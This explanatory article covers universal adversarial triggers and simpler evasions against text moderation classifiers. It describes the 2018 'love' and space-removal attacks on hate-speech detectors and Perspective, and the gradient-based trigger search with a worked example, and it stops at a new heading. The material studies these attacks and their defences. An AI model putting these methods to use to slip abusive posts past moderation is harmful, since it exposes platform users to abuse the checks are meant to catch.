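# Universal adversarial triggers against text moderation classifiers, and how evasions spread before platforms fix them

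## Text moderation classifiers and universal triggers

A text moderation classifier is a model that scores how likely a piece of writing is to break a platform's rules. Social networks, forums and comment sections use these classifiers because users post too much for people to review. A universal adversarial trigger, or universal trigger for short, is a fixed sequence of words or characters that pushes a classifier towards a chosen label when added to almost any text. Attackers usually want a moderation classifier to label text "harmless", so that abusive messages get through when the trigger is placed in front of them.

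Researchers have built universal triggers in the laboratory, but there is little public evidence that anyone has used an optimised one on a social platform. An optimised trigger is one whose words a computer search picked for their effect on the model, rather than one that users found by chance. The nearest published evidence comes from other areas of computer security, where attackers seem to use simpler methods. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) reports that real adversaries mostly attack machine-learning systems by simple means. For network intrusion detection, where classifiers look for hostile traffic, *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites the conclusion of Apruzzese and colleagues that "real attackers don't compute gradients". Gradients are the measurements of a model's internals that most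 optimised attacks rely on. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) gives two reasons: outsiders cannot see a deployed model's gradients, and nobody designed these systems for outsiders to query.

The second reason does not apply to social media, where anyone with an account can post something and see whether it stays up. The gap in the public record is also weak evidence that triggers are not being used, since a platform that caught one would have little reason to announce it. Laboratory work shows what triggers can do to a model, but most of what is known about the timing and spread of evasions on real platforms concerns other kinds.

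### One post through the pipeline

TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), filed with the state's attorney general, describes in unusual detail how the platform moderates a comment on a video. Automated systems check the comment before it appears. For text, they use keyword lists, which also catch variations of banned terms, and language-processing models that consider context, since some words are hateful in one sentence and fine in another. If the systems find nothing, the comment goes up. If they find a possible violation, they remove the comment when confidence is high and otherwise send it to a human moderator. TikTok applies automatic removal where violations are most clear-cut, giving nudity and youth safety as examples, so a borderline insult is presumably more likely to reach a person.

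A comment can still be moderated after it is published. Other users can report it, and TikTok uses software to resolve the obvious reports and people to review the new or complicated ones. TikTok may also send videos that gather many views back to moderators, but it describes this for videos, not for comments. Users can appeal if their posts are removed.

Meta's system is similar. One model predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and a separate system determines whether to delete it, demote it or send it to a reviewer, as Meta explained in *How enforcement technology works* (2022). Meta can therefore change how it acts on a score without retraining the model that produces it. Bullying is a typical case for human review because it often depends on the relationship between the people involved. Meta's *How review teams work* (2024) uses bullying as its example of a post that the technology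 may not classify confidently, which then goes to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge. User reports do not always reach a person, though, because Meta handles them automatically when its technology can analyse the content.

Human moderators mostly see posts that the classifier is unsure about, that other users report, or that become popular. No one reviews a post before publication if the classifier confidently scores it as harmless. An evasion that gets such a score avoids both removal and review, which matters because a human moderator is unlikely to be fooled by a few odd words at the start of a threat.

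The companies' own figures suggest that moderation depends heavily on the automated step. In the EU, TikTok's systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review in the second half of 2025, according to Global Dating Insights, a trade publication. TikTok's removal count for that period included comments for the first time. Meta reports in *How technology detects violations* that, for most categories, it finds more than 90% of violating content before any user reports it. Both percentages cover only violations on which the company eventually acted, so they exclude posts that evaded every check.

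### Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

Before a model scores a comment, software splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or single characters, and converts each token into numbers. The model computes its score from these numbers. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model whose input q combines an instruction, the written policy and the content. The model estimates P(y = 1 | q), the probability that the content violates the policy. The platform acts on content that scores above a threshold it has chosen. It may use two thresholds, a high one for automatic removal and a lower one for sending a post to a human reviewer.

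A false positive is a harmless post that the system treats as a violation, and a false negative is a violation that it lets through. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but adds many more false positives, because most posts are harmless. In an invented example, 5,000 of a million comments break the rules. At a strict threshold, the classifier catches 80% of the violations (4,000) and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless comments (995). At a lower threshold, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 2%. The lower threshold therefore catches 500 more violations, but nearly 19,000 more harmless comments are blocked or queued for review.

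Platforms handle so much content that even tiny error rates produce many mistakes. Meta warned that technology set too aggressively would remove millions of posts that break no rule. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company estimated that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter, or up to 100 million mistakes per hundred billion items. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled the false positives. TechArena (2026) reported that TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in the same quarter and reinstated 8.4 million of them after further review. That is nearly 5% of the removals, and it includes only the errors that TikTok corrected.

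Platforms sometimes raise their thresholds for removing content. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would tune its filters to require "much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Kayyali, 2025, *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). According to TechRound, violent and graphic material on Facebook then rose slightly, to roughly 0.09% of viewed content, and Meta attributed part of the increase to tuning its filters to reduce wrongful removals.

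Lowering the threshold would be a poor remedy for a trigger, even if each false positive did little harm, because the trigger lowers the comment's score. If an abusive comment scores 0.97 alone and 0.05 with the trigger attached, a threshold low enough to catch it would also catch a great deal of ordinary conversation.

### From keyword lists to models that read the policy

Automated moderation began with spam filters, lists of forbidden words and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026) traces its later development. In 2017 Facebook described its use of AI against violent extremist content as fairly recent. In 2020 the pandemic suddenly reduced the number of human moderators while social media use rose, and the automation that platforms adopted in response became permanent.

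A keyword list is easy to understand but also easy to evade with a misspelling, and it blocks people who quote a slur to object to it. Platforms next adopted trained classifiers, many of which start from BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018. BERT has learned general patterns of language from a large body of text, and a platform trains it further on posts that people have labelled as violating its rules or not. Staff turn the policy into guidelines, and annotators follow them to label the posts. The classifier learns the policy only through these labels, so a new rule requires new labels.

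With a large language model, a platform can put its policy directly into the prompt and change the rules by editing the text. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) describes gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that OpenAI released for this purpose, which takes a written policy and returns a decision with an explanation. This approach introduces a new sort of fragility. *Case as Judge* (2026) points out that verdicts depend on the prompt's format and length and on where the relevant information appears, and that a small change in the policy's wording can alter the decision on the same post.

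The newer systems have not fully replaced the older ones. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) reports that specialised classifiers still detect toxic and offensive language well. Cost, bias and weaker results outside English have limited the use of language models as stand-alone moderators, as *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* notes. TikTok still includes keyword lists among its methods and wrote in April 2026 that it was only starting to use large language models.

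Meta went further in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), announcing a phased move to what it calls AI-first enforcement, in which people write the policies, train and test the models, and make the highest-stakes decisions. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the new tools are built on large language models. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, citing the Financial Times, reported that language models had already taken over half of human review requests, with 90% planned for certain types of content by the end of 2026. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, drawing on the same reporting, dates the first half of that shift to 2025.

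How well this works is disputed. Meta says that in its tests the new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports that employees told the Guardian the systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and take down posts they should leave alone. Neither claim is direct evidence about deliberate evasion, because an average error rate on everyday posts does not show how a model handles text designed to fool it.

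Large platforms in 2026 use several different filters, so fooling one model may not be enough for an attacker. Platforms also change models. The Decoder reports that Meta recently told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own Muse Spark for moderation and support, so a trigger tuned to Gemini would have to work on Muse Spark as well.

### What makes a trigger universal

The idea came from image recognition. In 2017 Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed that adding one faint pattern to natural images could make a classifier misjudge most of them. An attacker can prepare the pattern beforehand and then add it to each image, as Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack*. Researchers in that field usually measure success by the fooling ratio, the percentage of inputs for which the pattern changes the model's prediction. "Universal" is therefore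 a matter of degree, and a trigger that fails on one message in five can still be called universal.

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to text in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. They defined triggers as sequences of tokens that cause a model to produce a specific prediction when attached to any input from a dataset, and they searched for tokens that work well on average over many inputs. They tested triggers on sentiment analysis, logical inference, question answering and text generation, but not on moderation, so how far the result extends to moderation classifiers is a separate empirical question.

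Universal triggers are easily confused with two other ways of getting past a classifier. In a per-message attack, the attacker searches for changes that get one particular message through, and those changes may not work on the next. A reusable evasion pattern is a recipe that works on many messages, such as misspelling the offensive word, but the altered text differs each time and the user has to understand the recipe well enough to apply it. A universal trigger is the same string every time, so the user only has to paste it.

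Access to the model matters mainly to whoever searches for the trigger. With white-box access, an attacker can see the model's internals, including its gradients. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the output, which *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, 2026) defines as the safe-or-unsafe decision and, where the system reveals it, a confidence score. An ordinary account gives roughly the decision alone, since the user sees only whether the post appears. Wallace and colleagues pointed out that attackers without white-box access can build a trigger on their own model, trained on similar data, and then try it on the target. Researchers call it transfer when the trigger works on both. Open-weight moderation models make it easier to build a trigger, because anyone can download and inspect one, but the trigger may not work on other models.

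Finding a trigger takes skill and either access to the model or a good substitute for it, but anyone can copy one without them. Wallace and colleagues gave this as a main reason to worry about universal attacks, since people can share a trigger and it works equally well for everyone who receives it. The observation that real attackers don't compute gradients is therefore only partly reassuring, because most of them wouldn't need to if one person did and shared the result.

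The same property helps the defender, at least in principle. A fixed string that appears in thousands of otherwise unrelated posts is conspicuous, and once a platform knows the string, it can search for it. Meta describes its technology as very good at catching repeated content and much worse at handling small differences in wording. An evasion that relies on a reusable pattern instead of a fixed string leaves no common string to block. Universal triggers may therefore spread fastest and also be the simplest to stop once someone notices them, so detecting them quickly matters a good deal.

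### The stages of an evasion

Whatever its kind, an evasion that catches on passes through roughly the same stages.

1. Discovery: someone learns that a string or a pattern works. With an optimised trigger this can take place on the attacker's own computer, where the platform has no chance of seeing it.
2. First use: someone posts violating text with the evasion on the live platform.
3. Copying: other people take it up. How fast depends on how much a copier has to understand.
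4. Detection: the platform notices, through user reports, through its own investigations or through outside groups. TikTok, for instance, has a reporting channel for organisations with safety expertise. The detection time runs from first use to this point.
5. Repair: the platform puts an effective fix into service. The repair time runs from detection to the fix.
6. Change by the attacker: people alter the string or the pattern and try again. Meta itself has named illicit drug sales and scams as areas where adversaries are "constantly changing their tactics", in a post that RTÉ quoted in March 2026.

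The stages can overlap. Ordinary users who find a trick while posting discover it and use it at the same time, and copying usually continues well after detection. The work needed for a repair also varies. Adding a string to a keyword list is a small change, while retraining a classifier requires new labelled examples. If a model classifies posts using a written policy in its prompt, staff can edit the prompt, but the new wording may change how the model classifies posts unrelated to the attack. Testing adds further delay, and Meta tests every new model in several phases before release. Users continue to see posts that evade moderation until the fix is deployed.

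## One added word against hate-speech detectors, 2018

An attacker can sometimes fool a classifier without searching for a trigger. In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) got hateful posts past several classifiers with changes anyone could type by hand. The study became known for one added word, "love", but the researchers never added it to an otherwise unaltered post, so the results support a narrower claim than the title suggests.

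The idea came from spam. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek described spammers padding their messages with words typical of legitimate email, and called this one of the most common ways to get past a filter. Gröndahl and colleagues thought hate speech research had neglected the problem.

### Seven classifiers and six changes

The researchers rebuilt seven classifiers from four earlier papers. Two were character models, which look for sequences of one to five characters. They were trained on Wikipedia edit comments, of which 13,590 were personal attacks and 102,274 were ordinary. The other five were word models trained on tweets. One used logistic regression, a simple statistical method, and four were neural networks. The Twitter datasets were smaller, and the smallest had only 414 hateful tweets.

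They then altered the hateful posts in each test set in six ways:

- swapping two letters inside a word
- replacing letters with numerals
- splitting words with extra spaces
- removing all the spaces
- adding 10 to 50 random words from the thousand most common in a large collection of books
- adding 10 to 50 words common in the harmless posts of the training data

None of these changes required white-box access, although the last assumed the attacker knew or could guess the harmless vocabulary. All six are reusable evasion patterns rather than universal triggers, because the altered text differs from post to post. Only a final test, which removed the spaces and then added "love", used a fixed word.

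The study measured performance by the F1 score for hateful posts, which combines precision (P, the share of flagged posts that are hateful) with recall (R, the share of hateful posts that the model flags): F1 = 2PR / (P + R). A drop in F1 can be roughly converted to an attack success rate. For example, a model that catches 75 of 100 hateful posts and wrongly flags 25 harmless ones has an F1 of 0.75. If an attack on the hateful posts lowers F1 to 0.48, the model catches about 39 of them.

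| Classifier | Training data | Unaltered | Spaces removed | 10–50 common words added | Spaces removed and "love" added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, characters | Wikipedia comments | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Simple neural network, characters | Wikipedia comments | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| CNN+GRU network, words | Tweets, hateful or not | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| CNN+GRU network, words | Tweets, racist or sexist or neither | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
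| CNN+GRU network, words | Tweets about refugees and Muslims | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| LSTM network, words | Tweets, racist or sexist or neither | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Logistic regression, words | Tweets, hateful, offensive or neither | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.00 |

The paper's caption describes the "love" scores as averages over hateful and ordinary posts, which is probably a mistake. The attack did not change ordinary posts, so an average that included them could hardly fall to zero. *Hate Speech Detection* (Pajola, 2018), a master's thesis on the same experiments, labels them as scores for hateful posts only.

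Removing the spaces was enough to defeat every word model, because it turns a whole post into one long word that the model has never encountered. Adding "love" could not measurably lower these models' F1 scores, which were already at or near zero, but it lowered F1 on the two character models by a further 0.01 and 0.02. In Technology Networks' *Hate Speech Detecting-AIs Tricked by Typos*, a republished university press release, Gröndahl called removing spaces the most powerful attack.

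Adding 10 to 50 words worked on both character and word models. Words from harmless posts in the training data did more damage than common English words, but the difference on the character models was only 0.01 to 0.02, so an attacker needed little knowledge of the training data.

### Why a friendly word can offset a hateful one

The mechanism is easiest to see in logistic regression. The model gives each word or character sequence a weight, positive if it is typical of hateful posts and negative if it is typical of harmless ones. It adds up the weights in a post to get the log-odds z, then converts z into the probability that the post is hateful, p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−z</sup>). Log-odds of zero correspond to a probability of 0.5.

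Take three invented posts and a friendly word with a weight of −2.5:

| Post | Log-odds before | Probability before | Log-odds after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.62 | −2 | 0.12 |
| B | 2 | 0.88 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| C | 4 | 0.98 | 1.5 | 0.82 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the model flags all three posts before the change and only post C afterwards. The word subtracts 2.5 from the score whatever else the post contains, so the same word can work on unrelated messages. On a platform that automatically removes posts above 0.95 and sends those above 0.5 to a reviewer, post C would now go to a reviewer instead of being removed automatically. A second friendly word of the same weight would lower its score to −1, a probability of 0.27.

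Gröndahl and colleagues saw this as a flaw in treating hate-speech detection as classification. A classifier scores a post by how much of it looks hateful, but people care whether any of it is hateful, so a threat followed by a compliment still counts as a threat. They suggested looking for hateful material as an anomaly and ignoring everything else, perhaps by going back to keywords. That would deal with the added words but bring back the familiar weaknesses of keyword lists.

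In a neural network, the effect of one word can depend on the others, so the network does not simply add up weights. The additive account approximates its behavior, and one has to check how good the approximation is.

### The test on Google's Perspective

Perspective is a free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, that scores comments from 0 to 1 for "toxicity", which roughly means rudeness likely to drive people out of a discussion. Gröndahl and colleagues could send it text and read the scores but could not see the model.

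One of their tests provides a small check on the additive account. They inserted the same curse word into four harmless sentences, which raised the scores from between 0.02 and 0.06 to between 0.68 and 0.85. In log-odds, the word added between 4.5 and 5.1 each time. This near-constant increase is what the additive account predicts, though four short sentences are not much evidence. One of the four already contained "love" and still scored 0.77 with the curse word in it, so "love" was not enough to offset the curse word.

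For the evasion test, Gröndahl and colleagues used nine insulting sentences from a 2017 study by Hosseini and colleagues, who had lowered the sentences' Perspective scores to between 0.02 and 0.20 by altering spelling, punctuation and spacing by hand. When the altered sentences were resubmitted, their scores were between 0.38 and 0.94. Google had evidently changed the model within about a year and a half, though it is unclear whether it was responding to the attack or retraining as usual.

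The new combination, removing the spaces and adding "love", still worked. It lowered the scores of all nine sentences from between 0.88 and 0.99 to 0.37 or less. Perspective described anything below 0.40 as unlikely to be toxic.

Pajola's thesis gives separate scores for some of the steps. With random common words added, eight of the nine sentences still scored above 0.5. Removing the spaces caused most of the drop, bringing the nine scores to between 0.39 and 0.56, with only one below 0.40. Adding "love" then brought the other eight below 0.40.

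Six of the nine sentences scored exactly 0.51 after their spaces were removed. A model that treats every run-together sentence as the same unknown word would produce this pattern. Aalto University's Secure Systems Group also inferred that Perspective was word-based in a blog post about the study, *How to evade hate speech filters with "love"* (2019).

The scores also allow a rough estimate of the effect of "love" alone. In the most common case, it lowered a sentence's score from 0.51 to 0.37, a change of about −0.6 in log-odds. The same change would lower an intact sentence's score from 0.95 to about 0.91, so on these figures one "love" would not have got an ordinary insult past Perspective. Nobody ran that test, and the real effect could have been larger.

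### Did training data matter more than design?

Gröndahl and colleagues concluded that researchers should worry less about model design and more about training data. Their results support this for accuracy on unaltered text. They trained four designs on each of four datasets and averaged the F1 scores for hateful and harmless posts. Within any one dataset, the best and worst designs differed by at most 0.07. Scores fell much further when a model was tested on a different dataset. Models trained on Wikipedia comments scored 0.86 on Wikipedia comments but between 0.24 and 0.50 on tweets, and no model scored above 0.51 on a dataset other than its own. Part of that drop must come from differences in what the datasets label as hateful, since a personal attack on a Wikipedia editor need not be racist or sexist.

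The argument is weaker for resistance to evasion, where the model's design made a large difference. When the researchers added common words, the CNN+GRU network's score fell from 0.76 to 0.64, while the score of an LSTM trained on the same racist and sexist tweets fell from 0.70 to 0.27. In the paper's figures, the LSTM did better on swapped letters (0.40 against 0.27) and numerals (0.19 against 0.09), although the paper describes the CNN+GRU as more resistant to every attack.

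The training data also mattered. The same CNN+GRU design, trained on the small dataset about refugees and Muslims, fell from 0.69 to 0.18 when the only change was adding common words. Labelling may also have helped the word-based logistic regression, which barely reacted to added words. Gröndahl and colleagues attribute this to its third category, because most of its non-hateful training tweets were labelled "offensive" and friendly words do not make a post look offensive.

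They also recommended character models as the best protection. This is reasonable, but they attacked character models only on Wikipedia comments, which averaged 84 words, and word models only on tweets, which averaged 20. The difference in results may therefore come partly from the texts. Against removed spaces, the character models were probably still more resistant because of their design, since they can find most of their familiar sequences in a run-together sentence. Training and testing the character models without spaces cancelled the attack completely and lowered F1 by 0.01 to 0.03.

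The character models had no clear advantage against added words. They lost about a third of their F1 score even though they classified longer comments, which should have diluted the extra words. Retraining on examples with added words recovered most of the loss.

### Character-level models after 2018

Later work made more progress on altered spelling and spacing than on added words. *No "Love" Lost* (Moh, Moh and Khieu, 2020) relied on evasive posts having to stay readable. If a person can recover the original wording, software may be able to do so before the classifier scores the post. The paper's defences cut the loss in F1 to between 0.01 and 0.1 for some attacks, without significant retraining. A correctly spelled friendly word is harder to counter this way because there is no error to reverse.

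Perspective did fairly well in an independent test two years after the "love" study. In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote short test cases for specific weaknesses in hate-speech models. Perspective correctly classified 98.6% of plainly worded expressions of hatred and 80.1% of hateful sentences with missing word boundaries. Two models built on BERT correctly classified 68.1% and 51.1% of the second group. But the missing-boundary test seems to have been milder than the 2018 attack, because the published example joins only two words.

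Jigsaw then developed a model that reads text as raw bytes, the units in which computers store characters. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes the model, which has no fixed vocabulary. At each position, it learns how much weight to give blocks of one to four bytes, so an unfamiliar spelling is not reduced to a single unknown word.

To test the model, they replaced up to half of the letters in English comments with lookalikes. All the models they compared got worse as more letters were replaced, but the byte-level model did best at every level above zero. They did not test adding harmless words, and reading text in smaller units gives no obvious protection against that, because a model can recognise every character of a friendly word and still count the word as evidence that the post is harmless.

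Jigsaw also limited the new model's first release, in December 2021, to ten new languages. It left the existing languages, including English, unchanged and planned to move them to the new model later.

In a bachelor's thesis, Wunderlin (2022) repeated the 2018 set-up with six character-level attacks on two German hate-speech models. The German models did better than the 2018 models, but very simple attacks still affected them strongly.

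### The end of Perspective

Perspective is in its last month. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw stopped taking access requests after February. Jigsaw says AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen. It is not offering direct help with moving to a replacement.

Perspective had been widely used since its launch in 2017. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and that publishers such as the New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems. The paper also criticises Jigsaw for retraining the model without version numbers or a public record of changes. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell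 by 49%. The nine scores from 2018 therefore describe only one version of Perspective and are weak evidence of how the service handles the same sentences now.

Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. After the shutdown, researchers will be able to compare new classifiers with those scores, but not to test Perspective on a newly altered sentence unless Jigsaw releases the model, as Hartmann and colleagues have asked.

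The replacements also have problems. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on datasets that Jigsaw published for its competitions, and OpenAI can change the model behind its free moderation service without changing the model's name. Some forums are switching to large language models. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a discussion thread for users of the Discourse forum software, one contributor says customers already use Discourse's language-model moderation feature to do everything Perspective did, with rules suited to each community. Another had found an earlier Gemini model wasn't good enough for their forum.

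## Triggers found by gradient search, 2019–2026

Gröndahl and colleagues chose the word "love" by hand. A year later, Wallace and colleagues used a computer search to select words by measuring their effect on the model. The search found triggers that few people would have guessed, and much of the later work on universal triggers builds on this method or is compared with it.

### What the search minimises

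The attacker first decides which wrong label the model should give. The best trigger, a*, is then the solution to

a* = arg min<sub>a</sub> E<sub>x∼D</sub> [ L(ỹ, f(a; x)) ]

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is a text, and D is the collection it comes from, such as all positive film reviews.
- a is a candidate trigger.
- a; x is the text with the trigger in front of it. The attacker can also put the trigger at the end.
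- f is the classifier, and f(a; x) is its output for the combined text.
- ỹ is the target label, here "negative".
- L is the loss, a number that gets smaller as the model gives the target label a higher probability.
- E is the average over the texts in D, and arg min<sub>a</sub> picks the trigger with the lowest average.

For classifiers, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the target label's probability. If the model gives a glowing review a 0.05 probability of being negative, the loss is 3.0, and a trigger that raises that probability to 0.90 reduces the loss to 0.1. Against a moderation classifier, D would be a collection of violating posts and ỹ would be "harmless".

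A per-message attack uses the same formula without the average. In either case, the attacker's goal is to maximise the number of wrong verdicts, but that number changes only when a review changes label, so it is little help in guiding the search. The search uses the loss instead, because it changes smoothly and shows which direction to go in even before any verdict has flipped.

### One replacement, worked through

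A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows 8 trillion three-word triggers, far too many to test individually. Wallace and colleagues therefore adapted HotFlip, an earlier method that attacks one text at a time and uses gradients to estimate the effect of each replacement.

The model represents every word as a list of numbers called a vector. The gradient measures how the loss would change if each of those numbers rose slightly. Suppose the trigger now contains a word with vector e, and the search is considering another word with vector e′. The estimated effect of the swap is

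change in loss ≈ (e′ − e) · g

where g is the gradient, averaged over a batch of texts. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results.

This invented example uses vectors of two numbers, though real ones have hundreds. The current word's vector is (1, 1), and the gradient is (0.4, −0.2).

| Candidate | Difference from the current word | Calculation | Estimated change in loss |
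|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | −1 × 0.4 + 0 × (−0.2) | −0.4 |
| (0, 2) | (−1, 1) | −1 × 0.4 + 1 × (−0.2) | −0.6 |
| (2, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 × 0.4 + 0 × (−0.2) | +0.4 |

The search selects (0, 2), which lowers the estimated loss most and so moves the model furthest towards the target label. The method takes little compute because a single gradient calculation provides these estimates for the whole vocabulary.

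The estimate treats the loss as a straight line, though, and swapping one word for another can be a large jump. The search therefore uses the estimates only to draw up a shortlist. In outline, it works like this:

1. Put a neutral trigger, such as "the the the", in front of a batch of texts.
2. Use the gradient to list the most promising replacements for one position. The sentiment tests used 20 candidates.
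3. Run the model with each candidate in place and keep the one with the lowest actual loss, or the best few.
4. Move to the next position, and repeat with new batches until the trigger stops improving.

Wallace and colleagues restarted the search from different random words, and it ended at about the same loss each time. They took this as a sign that a model has many effective triggers. Blocking one known string would leave the others working.

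### Film reviews and sentence pairs

The first test used short film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard research dataset, and targeted LSTMs, neural networks that read text word by word and were common before BERT. Wallace and colleagues barred the search from using words on a published list of sentiment terms, so it could not just add "awful" to a positive review. They searched for triggers on one set of reviews and measured the models' accuracy on another.

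For positive reviews, the search found "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut accuracy from 86.2% to 29.1% when placed in front of the text. A different three-word trigger cut accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Assuming neither trigger corrected any earlier mistakes, the first flipped about 66% of the reviews that the model had classified correctly, and the second about 73%. Longer triggers lowered accuracy more. In a separate comparison of lengths, accuracy on positive reviews fell to 46% with one word and 13% with ten.

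The search also worked on a model that builds its word vectors from characters. A single made-up word of four characters lowered the model's accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%. Reading text in smaller units had helped against altered spelling in the 2018 tests but did not prevent this attack.

The second test used SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, each made up of a premise and a hypothesis. The model classifies each pair by whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For example, "A man is playing a guitar on stage" entails "A man is playing music". Wallace and colleagues added one word to the start of the hypothesis. When that word was "nobody", one model labelled 99.43% of the entailment pairs as contradictions.

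The search used the averaged gradients of two models, ESIM and DA, but not those of a third, DA-ELMo. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the five best trigger words in each class.

| Correct label | ESIM | DA | DA-ELMo (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | −88.7 | −89.0 | −90.3 |
| Neutral | −80.9 | −63.7 | −64.1 |
| Contradiction | −8.0 | −18.2 | −19.4 |

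DA-ELMo, the held-out model, did no better than the DA model used in the search. The conditions favoured transfer, because DA-ELMo shares its basic design with DA and all three models were trained on the same sentence pairs. An attacker building a substitute for a platform's classifier would usually not know its design or training data.

Triggers transferred less evenly in a third test, on question answering. Removing any word from a trigger weakened it against the model used in the search, but removing certain words made some triggers stronger against another model. In one case the success rate rose from 49.7% to 72.9%. Those words had evidently exploited quirks of the original model. Wallace and colleagues had to query the second model to find out which words to drop, so an attacker who can test variations may be able to improve a trigger that transfers poorly at first.

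### When a trigger changes the meaning

"Nobody" is an awkward example of an attack because it can change a sentence's meaning. If adding "nobody" to the front of a hypothesis makes it contradict the premise, the model is right to label it a contradiction.

The problem is clearer in fact-checking, where a model decides whether evidence supports or refutes a claim. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes a search for universal triggers against such a model. Eight of the top 18 triggers were negations such as "nothing" and "neither". The strongest trigger reduced the model's F1 score to 0.014, but it also reversed the meaning of the claims. Effective triggers were harder to find when the search also had to preserve the claims' meaning.

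A trigger evades moderation only if a reader would still consider the post a violation, so a word that turns a threat into a denial of a threat doesn't count. Most studies of triggers deal with this by banning certain words or by assuming that a few extra words don't change the correct label. That assumption is safer for a word like "zoning" than for "nobody", which can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

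### Shortcuts in the training data

A single word can decide a model's label for almost any sentence pair, and Wallace and colleagues traced this to the way SNLI was made. Paid workers wrote the hypotheses to fit a requested label, and when they needed a contradiction, many wrote that nobody was there, that the man was asleep, or that the dog was a cat. A model trained on these sentences can learn that "nobody" or "sleeping" usually means contradiction and rely less on the premise.

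They measured how strongly each word is tied to a label with pointwise mutual information:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

The numerator is how often the word and the label occur together, and the denominator is how often they would do so by chance. If a third of all hypotheses are contradictions, but 90% of those containing a certain word are, the ratio is 0.90 / 0.33, or 2.7, and its natural logarithm is about 1. A word with no connection to the label would score 0.

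"Nobody" had the highest score of any word for contradiction, and most of the other triggers for that label ranked above the 99th percentile. The researchers then skipped the search and took words from the top of the list. Putting "no", "tv" or "naked" in front of the hypothesis lowered the DA model's accuracy on entailment pairs to 1–4%. This is better evidence than the rankings alone because it shows that the statistics can be used to predict which words will work.

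Shortcuts may also explain why hardly any trigger could make the models predict "entailment". Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models make this prediction when the premise and the hypothesis share words. One fixed word can't overlap with every premise, so a universal trigger couldn't exploit that shortcut.

In *MINIMAL*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) reached similar results without any training text. Their search first constructs strings of words that the model assigns to a label with high confidence, then looks for triggers that work on those strings instead of on real examples. On film reviews, the resulting trigger reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 93.6% to 9.6%, as did a trigger found with real reviews. *MINIMAL* reports excluding sentiment words, but both triggers contain words like "useless", so some of that drop probably reflects a real change in the reviews'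 tone.

The results are clearer for sentence-pair tasks. Singla and colleagues built some triggers from invented hypotheses alone, with no premises, and these worked about as well as the others. A model that relied on the premise should have been harder to fool this way. An attacker who has downloaded a model may therefore not need its training data.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that simple word associations could not fully account for the attacks on question-answering models. Triggers assembled from high-PMI words did only slightly better than the planned wrong answer alone, and far worse than triggers from the full search.

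If shortcuts are what the search finds, a defender can also plant one deliberately as a trap, which is the idea behind honeypots.

### None of these was a moderation classifier

None of the models in these experiments had learned to recognise abuse, threats or scams, so the drop to 29.1% does not show that seven in ten abusive posts would get past a filter.

In the review test, a trigger succeeded when "negative" became the more likely label. On a platform, it might instead have to push the score below the threshold for human review. A drop in accuracy does not measure how often triggers would do that.

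Whether moderation classifiers have comparable shortcuts depends on their training data. The 2018 tests suggest that some small hate-speech datasets contain them, since words typical of harmless posts lowered the scores of hateful ones. But large platforms don't publish their labelled posts, so outsiders cannot rank the words in them. A classifier may also treat "harmless" mainly as the absence of anything harmful. If so, it might be hard to push towards that label with a fixed string, for much the same reason that the SNLI models were hard to push towards entailment.

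### Triggers that read like English

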